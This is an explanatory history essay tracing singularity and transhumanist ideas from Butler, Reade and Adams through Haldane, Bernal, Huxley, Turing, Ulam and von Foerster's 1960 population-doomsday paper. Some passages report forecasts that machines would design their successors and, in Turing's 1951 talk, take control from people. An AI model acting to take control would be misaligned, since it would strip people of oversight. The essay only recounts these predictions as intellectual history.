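# How Singularity and Transhumanist Ideas Entered Science and Engineering in the Twentieth Century

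## What do the terms mean, and what is claimed about their history?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technical change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee, usually because a greater-than-human intelligence is driving it. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Both ideas took shape during the twentieth century in essays, novels, lectures and a few technical papers. By 2000, both had advocates among people working in artificial intelligence, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules).

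Historians and advocates disagree about how singularity and transhumanist ideas entered science and engineering. Several of the earliest authors were scientists and mathematicians, which is an obvious problem for the common account that the ideas began in marginal humanities writing and then moved into technical research. Testing that account requires care with the terms, because writers have used "singularity" for several different predictions and "transhumanism" for more than one programme.

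### Three meanings of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and himself an advocate, sorted the predictions into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

The school of accelerating change holds that new technology speeds the development of further technology. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date future inventions, including artificial intelligence, fairly precisely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

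An intelligence explosion is a runaway series of improvements in machine intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would start one. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away above a certain threshold. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to k further improvements of similar size. The total is then 1 + k + k² + k³ + … If k is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − k), so a k of 0.9 turns one improvement into ten before the process dies away. If k is above 1, the total grows until physical limits stop it. Nuclear chain reactions have the same threshold, a comparison Yudkowsky makes.

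Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, gave "singularity" its event horizon sense. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind from anything before it. The strong version holds that we could not predict that future at all, because anyone who could predict what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who played at its level.

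The three core claims are compatible, but the strong versions contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years) past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict the state of the world in 2099. If the strong horizon claim is right, nobody can predict what the world will be like after those machines arrive. The forecast also assumes that research will continue at its present pace, but in a strong intelligence explosion it would speed up to the pace of the machines.

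Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds that every careful version of the singularity idea combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Not everyone accepts all three. In Eden's summary, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step need not matter more than earlier jumps in complexity. Eden also distinguishes a singularity brought about by machines from one in which people amplify their own intelligence. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite a count of nine overlapping theories and judge the most consequential to be the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and the merger of human biology with machine intelligence.

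These distinctions matter for the history because the different senses originated with different people, so anyone who says where "the singularity" began should explain which sense they mean. Fisher and Severini point out that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, an early statement of accelerating change. The idea of an intelligence explosion came from a statistician.

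### Transhumanism and the posthuman

The Oxford English Dictionary added "transhumanism" in 2008. IEET's *OED adds "transhumanism"* (2008) gives the definition as a belief that humanity can evolve beyond its current limitations, "esp. by the use of science and technology". The "esp." allows the definition to include the usage of Julian Huxley, the British evolutionary biologist who brought the word into English in the 1950s. Huxley speculated freely about technology elsewhere, but the anthropologist Farman observes in *Transhumanism* (2022) that Huxley doesn't mention it in his 1957 essay "Transhumanism" and instead calls for "techniques of spiritual development". The later movement made technology central, so the presence or absence of the word doesn't establish whether a text contains that movement's programme.

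The "should" in the definition also matters. Max More, a philosopher who led the movement in the 1990s, has described transhumanism as partly an area of study that covers both the promise and the dangers of enhancement technologies. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* objects that this underplays transhumanists' faith that the technologies will do more good than harm. The objection seems fair, since a toxicologist can study performance-enhancing drugs without being a transhumanist.

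A posthuman is a being descended from humans or made by them, with capacities far beyond theirs. Transhumanists have different ideas about how such beings would come about. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, examines mainly American sources from the 1960s onward on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. The study distinguishes three conceptions of the posthuman future, "Promethean, spontaneous, and scalar", in which different forces drive history: the unlimited liberty of the individual, the ordering power of the market, and the rational summing of interests over the long term.

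Humanities scholars also use "posthumanism" for a family of positions that deny humans a privileged place above animals, things and their environment. Farman treats transhumanism as part of the same broad turn away from the human, but most of these positions have nothing to do with building superior beings. A search for "posthuman" in literary journals will therefore find much writing that had no influence on robotics.

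People can hold either idea without the other. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took forecasts of superhuman machines seriously in his 2000 article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and concluded that humanity should give up developing AI, nanotechnology and genetics. He believed in something close to a singularity but did not want to bring it about. The British philosopher David Pearce has a transhumanist goal that does not depend on machines smarter than their makers. He wants to abolish suffering by redesigning the brain, with drugs in the short term and perhaps genetic engineering later. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, reports that transhumanists disagree about the singularity, with some thinking it likely and others doubting that AI will ever bring any sudden change.

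### The common account and its four claims

Bostrom, a philosopher, also supplies a compact version of the common account. Human-like automata, he writes, "graduated from the kindergarten of mythology to the school of science fiction" and went on from there to technological prediction. Later he remarks that over the previous couple of decades "academia has picked up the ball". His full narrative is less tidy than these phrases, since its twentieth century opens with a biochemist, J. B. S. Haldane. The tidy version nevertheless makes four separate claims, and each of them could be true while the others are false:

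1. Origin: the ideas came from humanities writing.
2. Marginality: that writing stood at the edge of intellectual life.
3. Transmission: researchers got the ideas from it.
4. Timing: the ideas had a real place in science and engineering by 2000.

Showing where these ideas originated requires dated texts that give the earliest clear statement of each idea, and of each sense of the singularity, along with the occupation of the person who made it. The text's genre has to be recorded separately from the author's occupation, because a biochemist's popular essay is neither a humanities text nor a scientific paper, and an advocate of either view could claim it. Published dates can also be wrong by enough to change who appears to have come first. Several academic articles put Huxley's first use of "transhumanism" in 1927, but *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) accepts a corrected date of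 1951, when he used the word in a lecture. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, traces that lecture to a sketch Huxley made in February of that year.

Whether this writing was marginal depends on how it was received, so the evidence lies in publishers, sales, reviews and citations. It also depends on whose view is being considered, because an author can be famous with the public and have no standing among scientists. Dunér relates that by the 1930s readers of *The Spectator* had ranked Huxley above Bertrand Russell and Ernest Rutherford among "Britain's five best brains", so he was hardly a marginal figure in intellectual life. Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who launched cryonics in the 1960s, is harder to classify. His book went into eleven languages and he appeared on Johnny Carson's television show, but he did not attract a large following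 or, at the time, any volunteers for freezing.

Transmission is the hardest of the four to establish. A resemblance between two texts does not show that the earlier one was the source. Skinner (1966), in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, gives the example of a historian who says that Hobbes influenced Locke because Hobbes's characteristic doctrines reappear in Locke. The match could be chance, or Locke could have taken the doctrines from a third writer with similar views. If the historian claims only that Locke echoes Hobbes, the claim loses its content, since many other authors would produce the same echoes. The historian has then reported only that reading Locke sometimes reminds him of Hobbes.

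Historians usually try to strengthen a claim of influence with more evidence, such as proof that Locke owned the books, read them, cited them or talked about them. Skinner was not satisfied even with that, and concluded that historians who trace influences are betting and guessing. This seems too severe, since a letter, a footnote or an attendance list can make a claim of influence much more likely. Ideally, a historian can identify a carrier, meaning a person, magazine, meeting or organisation that, according to surviving records, passed the ideas from one group to another. The historian also needs some reason to think that the recipients had not met the ideas elsewhere or worked them out alone. Working them out alone is a serious possibility for the singularity, because everyone in computing could see the machines getting faster, and two engineers watching the same trend might well reach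 the same conclusion without having read the same novel.

A shared term can be misleading evidence of influence. In 1972, fifteen years after Huxley's essay, Ettinger wrote of "transhumanity" as a human goal. But Farman notes that Ettinger never refers to Julian Huxley, although he gives several pages to Julian's brother Aldous, the author of *Brave New World*. This evidence doesn't show whether Ettinger picked up the word second-hand, forgot where he had seen it, or made it up.

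Some enthusiasts seem to have discovered Huxley only after they had a movement. In April 1998, ten years after the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, Quinn (1998) sent a message titled *The first transhumanist* to the mailing list of the Extropians, a mainly Californian, libertarian group of transhumanists. Quinn asked whether anyone there knew Huxley's writing, and thought that Huxley had coined the term "transhumance", which means the seasonal movement of livestock. One member's question does not show what the others had read, but it is some evidence against the view that the Extropians consciously followed Huxley.

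When these ideas entered science depends on what counts as acceptance, which can be divided into three levels. Appearance means that somebody has published the idea in a technical venue, use means that other researchers build on it, and support means that institutions fund or endorse it. The singularity had clearly reached the first level, since Good's argument came out in a volume of *Advances in Computers* and Vinge wrote his 1993 paper for NASA. These publications don't show whether NASA believed in the idea. Citing an idea also doesn't always count as use. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, for example, discussed molecular assemblers in print to argue that they were impossible.

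Nanotechnology shows how confusing the levels can mislead. Bostrom writes that worldwide research funding for the field came to billions of dollars by 2005, but that little of the funded work fitted the vision of Eric Drexler. Drexler was the engineer whose 1986 book proposed molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Bostrom also says that the mainstream field had tried to distance itself from Drexler's claims. Most of the money therefore went to work that shared the name "nanotechnology" but not Drexler's idea, so the total is not good evidence of support for him.

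### Histories written by participants

Much of the available history comes from people with a stake in it. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Pearce in 1998. In his own history of transhumanism, he refers to himself in the third person and at one point lists himself with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He openly says the association was meant to develop a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism". A historian with that aim has reasons to look for distinguished predecessors, to describe a steady growth in academic acceptance, and to say little about embarrassing connections.

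Bostrom's history of transhumanism begins with Gilgamesh and continues through Pico della Mirandola, Francis Bacon, Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin. Bacon's *Novum Organum* appeared in 1620, and More once suggested restarting the calendar from that year. Dunér objects to such long histories because, if every attempt to expand the boundaries of the human condition counts as transhumanism, all of human history counts, and historians have no distinct development to date or explain.

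Bostrom condemns the eugenics movement at some length and introduces Huxley as a distinguished biologist, the first director-general of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund, but he does not connect Huxley to the movement. Dunér records that Huxley was a Fellow of the Eugenics Society from 1925 and its president from 1959 to 1962.

Repetition also makes weak evidence seem stronger. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled, in a tribute to the late John von Neumann, a conversation about technology approaching "some essential singularity". Eden, in a report from a think tank devoted to the subject, writes that von Neumann "forecasted" the event. Fisher and Severini, writing as political scientists, attribute the story to "Singularitarian lore". Some mistakes are plainer. The *Report on the Meaning of Transhuman* from Humanity+, formerly Bostrom and Pearce's association, describes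 Huxley as a Catholic priest, although he was an atheist and the first president of the British Humanist Association.

Academic histories can inherit these problems. The historian Elise Bohan has called the supposed link between Huxley and the modern movement an error, but Dunér points out that she based this conclusion on remarks by More and his wife Natasha Vita-More, both leaders of that movement. Skinner's warning about testimony applies here, because people may name an influence that is prestigious or leave out one that is awkward, and historians usually cannot tell. Dunér also notes that critics often bring up eugenics to discredit present-day transhumanists without clearly establishing the connection.

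The participants are still useful witnesses. They were at the meetings and on the mailing lists, and they are often the best available source for who founded what and when. Their admissions deserve particular weight. Bostrom, for example, concedes that cryonics remained on the fringe and that mainstream nanotechnologists kept their distance from Drexler, though his association would have preferred otherwise.

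## Did the ideas begin in the humanities?

Transhumanists often trace their modern ancestry to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who wrote a history of human progress in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from arrest. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Condorcet supposes that medicine might lengthen life without fixed limit, until people died only of accidents or a very slow wearing out, though he did not expect anyone to become immortal.

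Dunér argues that Enlightenment thinkers could not have seen humanity as an unfinished biological species, and that they hoped to improve it by rearranging society. Condorcet's remarks on medicine don't quite fit this account, since an indefinitely long life would be a large biological change. But he wrote 65 years before Darwin's *Origin of Species* and had no theory that would lead him to expect a successor to human beings.

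### Before the First World War

Samuel Butler took up the question of what would succeed humans almost as soon as Darwin had raised it. Butler had studied classics at Cambridge and was farming sheep in New Zealand, and he became famous as a novelist only later. In 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines". Butler treated machines as a new kind of life, bred by people and evolving much faster than animals. He predicted that humans would one day stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans, and he called for a war to destroy every machine while there was still time. The letter is partly a joke, and it is hard to tell how much of it he meant.

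Butler's machines still needed people to improve them. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* traces his warning through later fiction, including S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), in which machines learn to design their own offspring and the human race dies out. The story appeared 36 years before Good's paper on the intelligence explosion. Some of this tradition reached computing, since Alan Turing later cited Butler.

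Winwood Reade, a British explorer and novelist, put much more of the later programme into one book, *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), a history of the world that ends with its future. According to Critical Posthumanism, an online reference work, Reade foresaw the settlement of space, new kinds of human body, immortality, hive minds, and a godlike humanity ruling the universe. The scholar Christopher Coenen concludes that the book "developed the blueprint for the ideological nucleus of modern transhumanism". If Coenen is right, there is a good case for the common account of where the ideas began, because Reade was neither a scientist nor an engineer and wrote half a century before the biologists.

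Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and Orthodox religious thinker of the same period, held that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect all the dead and to settle other worlds to make room for them. Friends published most of his work after he died in 1903. Critical Posthumanism reports that some scholars consider him the first transhumanist, and that he inspired the Russian movement Cosmism. He has a strong claim to have come first, but he may not have influenced the British and American movement.

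In 1904 Henry Adams set out his law of acceleration in a chapter of his autobiography. He roughly estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase overall, because people mined more coal and got three or four times as much power from each ton.

Doubling at a fixed interval never reaches an end point. Adams first calculated a date for one in 1909, when he extended his law from power to what he called "Thought". In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" he borrowed the idea from physical chemistry that a substance passes through phases such as solid, liquid and gas. He proposed that thought also passes through phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the phase before. He dated the Mechanical phase from 1600 and tried two possible endings for it.

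| Phase | If the Mechanical phase ended in 1900 | If it ended in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 300 years | 400 years |
| Electric | √300, about 17 years, to 1917 | √400, 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | √17, about 4 years, to 1921 | √20, about 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

At the end of the Ethereal phase, thought would reach the limit of its possibilities. Fisher and Severini cite the later of the two dates, 2025. The arithmetic has a serious flaw, because the result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60. If Adams had counted in months, the Electric phase would have lasted 60 months, or five years, and ended in 1905, before he wrote the essay.

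Adams was a humanities scholar who had an early and fairly exact version of the singularity, in the sense of accelerating change. He was prominent, as a former Harvard professor and the great-grandson of a president, but his 1909 essay wasn't published until after his death. Fisher and Severini add that most accounts of the singularity movement overlook him. He is therefore good evidence that the idea began in the humanities, but not that engineers got it from there.

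### The biochemist, the crystallographer and the novelist

In 1923, J. B. S. Haldane, a biochemist at Cambridge, read a paper called *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* to a student society. It came out the next year as a small book for general readers. Haldane proposed that humans should take control of their own evolution. Politicians had always had to find institutions that suited human character, but he thought selective breeding might make character as easy to change as institutions. His most radical suggestion was ectogenesis, or growing embryos outside the womb. He thought each generation would be more capable than the last if the embryos came from a small number of men and women whom he considered superior.

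He expected people to be disgusted. Physical inventions had always struck someone as an insult to a god, he wrote, but "every biological invention is a perversion". The book became a bestseller, and Bertrand Russell wrote a gloomy reply, *Icarus*, warning that without more kindness in the world, technical power would mainly help people harm one another.

Haldane kept writing for a wide public. The preface to his next collection, *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (Haldane, 1927), lists the periodicals that had printed the pieces, among them the *Daily Mail*, the *Manchester Guardian* and the *Rationalist Annual*. The book had reached its fourth impression by 1929. One essay, "The Last Judgment", is a history of humanity told by its descendants on Venus 40 million years from now. They have become a telepathic super-organism and no longer regard the individual as an end in itself.

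J. D. Bernal, a younger colleague who used X-rays to study the structure of crystals, thought Haldane's method was too slow. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), another short book for general readers, he distinguished two ways of altering the species. The first was to change the hereditary material, as Haldane wished, but Bernal thought the results would never exceed what flesh and blood can do. The second was to rebuild the living body directly. He argued that people had already begun to do this with clothes and spectacles, and that the decisive step would be to put foreign parts inside the body.

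His reason for replacing the body was efficiency. In a civilised worker, he wrote, the limbs are parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy in the food, while the organs wear themselves out supplying them. What mattered was the brain, and experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive on a supply of fresh blood, which he reckoned was three-quarters of the way to doing it with a person. Surgeons would then connect the nerves to apparatus, since nerve impulses are electrical. From there he described a life in stages:

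1. **Larva.** A person begins in one of Haldane's ectogenetic factories and spends 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, free for dancing, poetry and love.
2. **Chrysalis.** Surgeons transform the existing organs and graft on new senses and new means of movement. The patient then has to learn how to use them.
3. **Mechanised adult.** The brain sits in a short rigid cylinder, in circulating fluid, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system to keep its blood fresh. It sees through periscopes, telescopes and microscopes, handles objects with limbs like a crustacean's, and can operate detached sense organs and tools at a great distance. It might live for three hundred or even a thousand years.
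4. **Compound mind.** If a nerve can connect to an electrical device, it can also connect to another person's brain, by wire or by radio. Temporary links for shared work become permanent. As old members die new ones replace them, and because the group already holds the memories of the dead, the compound mind is practically immortal.

Bernal thought the minds in a group would eventually divide the labour and form a hierarchy. Later, artificial material would take over some of the brain's functions. He believed that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic one would not break the continuity of consciousness. Advocates of mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mental processes from the brain to a computer, later needed much the same assumption.

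Bernal asked readers to take his account of the surgery "rather as a fable", because the sciences involved were too young for exact predictions. He was much bolder about the general direction, and gave the whole picture or something like it "about an even chance of occurring", though he conceded that it seemed unbelievable and amounted to creating one or more new species. He called the settlement of space and the mechanisation of the body complementary, because a brain without most of its body would cope better away from the Earth. Unmodified people could stay behind in what he described as a human zoo, so well run that they would not notice their keepers.

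For Olaf Stapledon, the best documented influence runs from scientists to the novelist, whereas the common account would suggest that novelists supplied these ideas and scientists then adopted them. Stapledon was a British philosopher and novelist whose *Last and First Men* (1930) follows a long succession of human species across the solar system. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) finds that he drew heavily on Haldane and Bernal, and SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* notes that he acknowledged Bernal's book in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937). Fiction also influenced the scientists, since *Cosmos-Politanism* names H. G. Wells as a significant influence on both Haldane and Bernal. But Wells had trained in biology before he wrote novels, so even this influence did not begin wholly outside science.

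### Where did the word "transhumanism" come from?

None of these writers called the programme transhumanism. The word has a separate history, much of it religious and literary. In the early fourteenth century Dante made up the Italian verb *trasumanar* for going beyond the human condition on the way to God. Henry Francis Cary's English translation of 1814 uses "transhuman", and an American dictionary of the 1940s defined the adjective as "superhuman".

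The earliest known user of the "-ism" was an engineer. Olivier Dard and Alexandre Moatti, in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, attribute it to Jean Coutrot, a graduate of the École polytechnique who wanted to organise the French economy on rational lines. In May 1939 he lectured on *transhumanisme* at a conference he had arranged at Pontigny, in Burgundy. He gave the word three meanings:

- an ideology that could unite different psychological types of people;
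- a humanism that develops through time, since humans have changed and will change again;
- the sum of all existing humanisms.

Only the second is close to the modern sense. Coutrot called the word an "indispensable" neologism in a letter to the Nobel-winning surgeon Alexis Carrel. Dunér dates Coutrot's use of it to 1937, but the earliest examples that Dard and Moatti give are from May 1939. Moatti has since written a book on the French roots of transhumanism. The reviewer for La Vie des idées found the book useful but open to criticism, and noted that it defines transhumanism very broadly.

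Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, was using similar words at about the same time. He believed that evolution was moving towards greater consciousness. It had produced human beings and, with them, the noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth, and it would end in a supreme consciousness that he called Omega. He wrote his main book, *Le Phénomène humain*, between about 1938 and 1940. The Catholic Church banned him from publishing his ideas, and the book was published only after he died in 1955. He worked as a scientist, but the book's argument about the purpose of evolution is theology.

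Dunér finds forms of "trans-human" in Teilhard's writing from the late 1930s and cites his 1937 essay "L'Énergie humaine". Dard and Moatti record that Coutrot's circle held a public reading of the essay in 1938, and that Coutrot was astonished at how closely it matched his own work. Coutrot could therefore have taken the prefix from Teilhard, but Dard and Moatti also raise the possibility that Teilhard later switched to "ultra-human" because Coutrot had already claimed "trans-human".

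Coutrot and his wife were friends of Aldous Huxley, Julian's brother. The word might have passed from Coutrot through Aldous to Julian, or in the opposite direction, but Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will be able to settle the question. Another suggestion is that Julian found the word in a 1940 article by the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall, who applied it to St Paul. Dunér knows of no precise evidence for this, nor of any correspondence between Julian and Lighthall.

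Huxley's private papers suggest a simpler answer, that he took the word from T. S. Eliot. In a February 1951 note sketching the idea, Huxley wrote that the doctor in Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* uses the word "trans-human", and then asked, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He seems to have been writing from memory, because in the line Dunér quotes from the play, another character, Julia, speaks to the doctor about the process by which a human being is "Transhumanised". Coutrot or Teilhard may have made the word sound familiar, but Eliot is the only source Huxley named. Natasha Vita-More's *Transhuman and Transhumanism* also traces the word through literature, from Dante to Eliot.

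According to the same note, "trans-" was chosen because it suggested transformation, implied that the average of humanity was not enough, and could replace "evolutionary", which sounded too much like the biological past. Huxley first used the word in public that April, in a Washington lecture that the journal *Psychiatry* then printed. He defined transhumanism there as the idea of humanity trying to overcome its limitations and reach "fuller fruition". Most readers first saw the word in his 1957 essay collection *New Bottles for New Wine*. He also published a revised edition of his 1927 book *Religion Without Revelation* that year, which is probably how the mistaken date of 1927 arose.

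Huxley believed that natural selection had almost stopped producing major advances, and that the only one in the past ten million years was the human species. Evolution would now continue through conscious human choice. In the 1957 essay he compared humanity to someone who has suddenly become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". Some scholars think he had only social and spiritual progress in mind. Dunér argues from his wider writings that he also wanted to improve people biologically, by eugenics and other means, and even imagined a new species. Bell and Taillandier stress that he saw barriers to what humans could biologically achieve and considered travel to other planets a very remote prospect. His formula in 1957 was "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The biologist who named the programme was considerably more cautious than the scientists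 who had described it in the 1920s, such as Bernal, who had called normal man an evolutionary dead end.

Huxley and Teilhard met in Paris in 1946 and became friends. They agreed that evolution had a direction and that humanity needed a new system of belief. Dunér shows that Huxley had published most of these views decades earlier. Teilhard had read Huxley before they met, and always credited him with the phrase about man as evolution conscious of itself. Huxley took the words "noosphere" and "psychosocial" from Teilhard. Some writers also credit Teilhard with Huxley's philosophy, but Dunér finds no radical change in Huxley's thinking after they met.

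### The case for an interwar beginning

The political theorists Bell and Taillandier observe that most histories treat transhumanism as a product of the years after 1945, a response to totalitarianism that then drew on AI and on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. They challenge this chronology by starting earlier, with Haldane and Bernal. The First World War had discredited the nineteenth century's faith in steady progress, and the Soviet Union seemed to offer a model of a scientifically planned society. Most biologists had by then accepted natural selection. The combination of Darwin's theory with Mendel's genetics, to which Haldane contributed some of the mathematics, allowed writers to present the redesign of humans as an extrapolation from known science.

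Older authors had also wanted to improve human beings but lacked the science. Friedrich Nietzsche, often suggested as a founder of transhumanism, wrote that man is something to be overcome, but Bostrom points out that he meant personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals. Eugenicists did draw on science, and they too wanted healthier and longer-lived people. According to Bell and Taillandier, the transhumanists differed from eugenicists in their cosmic ambitions, since Haldane and Bernal expected redesigned humans to spread through the solar system.

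The argument is persuasive about when the programme acquired a scientific basis, but weaker on who had the ideas first. Bell and Taillandier deliberately chose authors whom scholars already regard as important. This is a reasonable way to study political thought, but it would miss earlier writers whom scholars had neglected. Reade had written about a cosmic destiny for a physically altered humanity in 1872. Bell and Taillandier's claim that Haldane and Bernal had a "huge influence" on later futurists also needs more support than they give it. They quote Arthur C. Clarke, who called Bernal's book the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made, and the sociologist James Hughes, who called transhumanists the "descendants of Haldane" in 2004, long after the movement had formed.

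Their account also covers only half of the history. Bernal's mechanised brains are human brains, and neither he nor Haldane gave much attention to machines that might think for themselves. Bell and Taillandier likewise describe interwar transhumanists as concentrating on biology, with computing and AI becoming part of transhumanism only from the early Cold War. Transhumanism could therefore have begun between the wars even if the idea of the singularity had a quite different origin.

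### Were these authors marginal?

Humanities writing supplied some of transhumanism's goals but few of its methods. Reade and Fedorov wanted to defeat death and settle other worlds, but a biochemist and a crystallographer explained how people might be bred, rebuilt and connected. The humanities have a stronger claim to the ideas of machine successors and accelerating change, since neither Butler nor Adams was a scientist by profession.

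Occupation is only a rough guide, though. Haldane's degree was in classics, and he named his book after a figure from Greek myth. The famous interwar texts are best described as speculative essays that scientists wrote for the public, drawing on their own fields and on novels they had read. None was a scientific paper, so ideas such as ectogenesis and the brain in a cylinder could gain the prestige of science without passing peer review or any other scientific test.

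A few of these authors could be called marginal. Butler's letter appeared in a colonial newspaper, and Fedorov published very little in his lifetime. But Haldane's books sold well, and his essays ran in national newspapers. Bernal was only 28 in 1929 and had yet to earn most of his reputation, but a newspaper in New Zealand covered his book under the headline *The Man of the Future*, calling it a "briskly dogmatic and provocative essay by a young Cambridge scientist".

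Huxley was central to public life but lost standing among scientists because of these ideas. He was still famous in 1951, but most other biologists had given up looking for progress or purpose in evolution. He wrote the foreword to the 1959 English edition of Teilhard's book. In a 1961 review, the zoologist Peter Medawar dismissed most of the book as "nonsense" and held Huxley partly responsible for its success.

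## How did mathematicians and computer scientists arrive at the singularity?

In 1951, the year of Huxley's Washington lecture on transhumanism, the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk on BBC radio about machines overtaking the human mind. Turing had described the general-purpose computer on paper in 1936 and was now working with an early one at Manchester. He spoke on *The '51 Society*, a programme in which a panel argued with each guest after his talk. The regular panellists included Turing's colleague Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

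In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) thought that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could "sharpen their wits" by talking to each other. He expected them to take control at some stage, and mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which expanded Butler's 1863 letter about machines.

Butler's work is a humanities text that influenced a computer scientist, though only to a limited extent. It gave Turing a picture of the outcome, but his reasons for expecting that outcome came from his own work on how machines might learn. Turing also did not describe an intelligence explosion, because his machines improve by conversation and he did not suggest that they would design their successors.

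### Ulam's sentence about von Neumann

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, died in February 1957. The American Mathematical Society asked his friend Stanislaw Ulam to write about his life and work. That December, Ulam (1957) sent a first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, saying he had written it in haste to meet a deadline.

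In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The word "singularity" may be Ulam's own, because he quotes von Neumann directly in the sentence before but not in this one. That direct quotation is about a different worry, that humanity might lose interest in science. Ulam doesn't date the conversation or mention thinking machines.

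Later writers have read more into Ulam's sentence. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, dates von Neumann's idea to the 1940s, but Ulam's article contains no support for that date.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. Often the function goes to infinity there, as 1/(1 − t) does when t approaches 1. Near an *essential* singularity, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit, finite or infinite. On his next page, Ulam used another term from the same branch of mathematics, writing that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond its original region. The method fails at a singularity. Ulam may have meant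 "essential" in the everyday way, but if he meant it technically, he was describing a point past which nobody can extrapolate history, which is close to the event horizon sense.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in November 1960, gave a singularity a specific date. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, wrote it with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The paper was about population, not machines, but its mathematics shows what it takes for growth to reach infinity at a finite date.

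Suppose first that births exceed deaths by the same percentage every year, whatever the size of the population. Growth is then proportional to size:

dN/dt = aN

Here N is the number of people, t is time and a is the growth rate per head. The population grows exponentially, doubling at a fixed interval. It becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

In most species a falls as N rises, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster thought that people were different because they can communicate and form coalitions, and he went as far as to treat humanity as a single player in a game against nature. More people could then produce better technology and better living conditions, so a would rise with N. If a is proportional to N, growth is proportional to the square of the size:

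dN/dt = cN²

The solution, called hyperbolic growth, is N = 1/(c(T − t)), where c is a constant and the starting size determines the date T. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares hyperbolic and exponential growth for something that starts at size 1 and first doubles after four years.

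| Years passed | Size under exponential growth | Size under hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | infinite |

The hyperbolic doublings take 4 years, 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. There are infinitely many, but together they take only 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 years.

Von Foerster and his students did not simply assume the square. They let growth be proportional to N raised to the power 1 + 1/k, and looked for the k that best fitted 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The answer was 0.990, give or take 0.009, which makes the power almost exactly 2. With t as the calendar year, their formula was:

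N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Von Foerster's formula matched the population estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent. Its doomsday date, 2026.87, falls in the middle of November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

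The formula worked well for about 30 years. For 1990, it gives 5.0 billion people, close to the actual 5.3 billion or so. *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the formula was more accurate than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s and began to fail around 1993. For 2020, it gives about 27 billion, more than three times the actual 7.9 billion.

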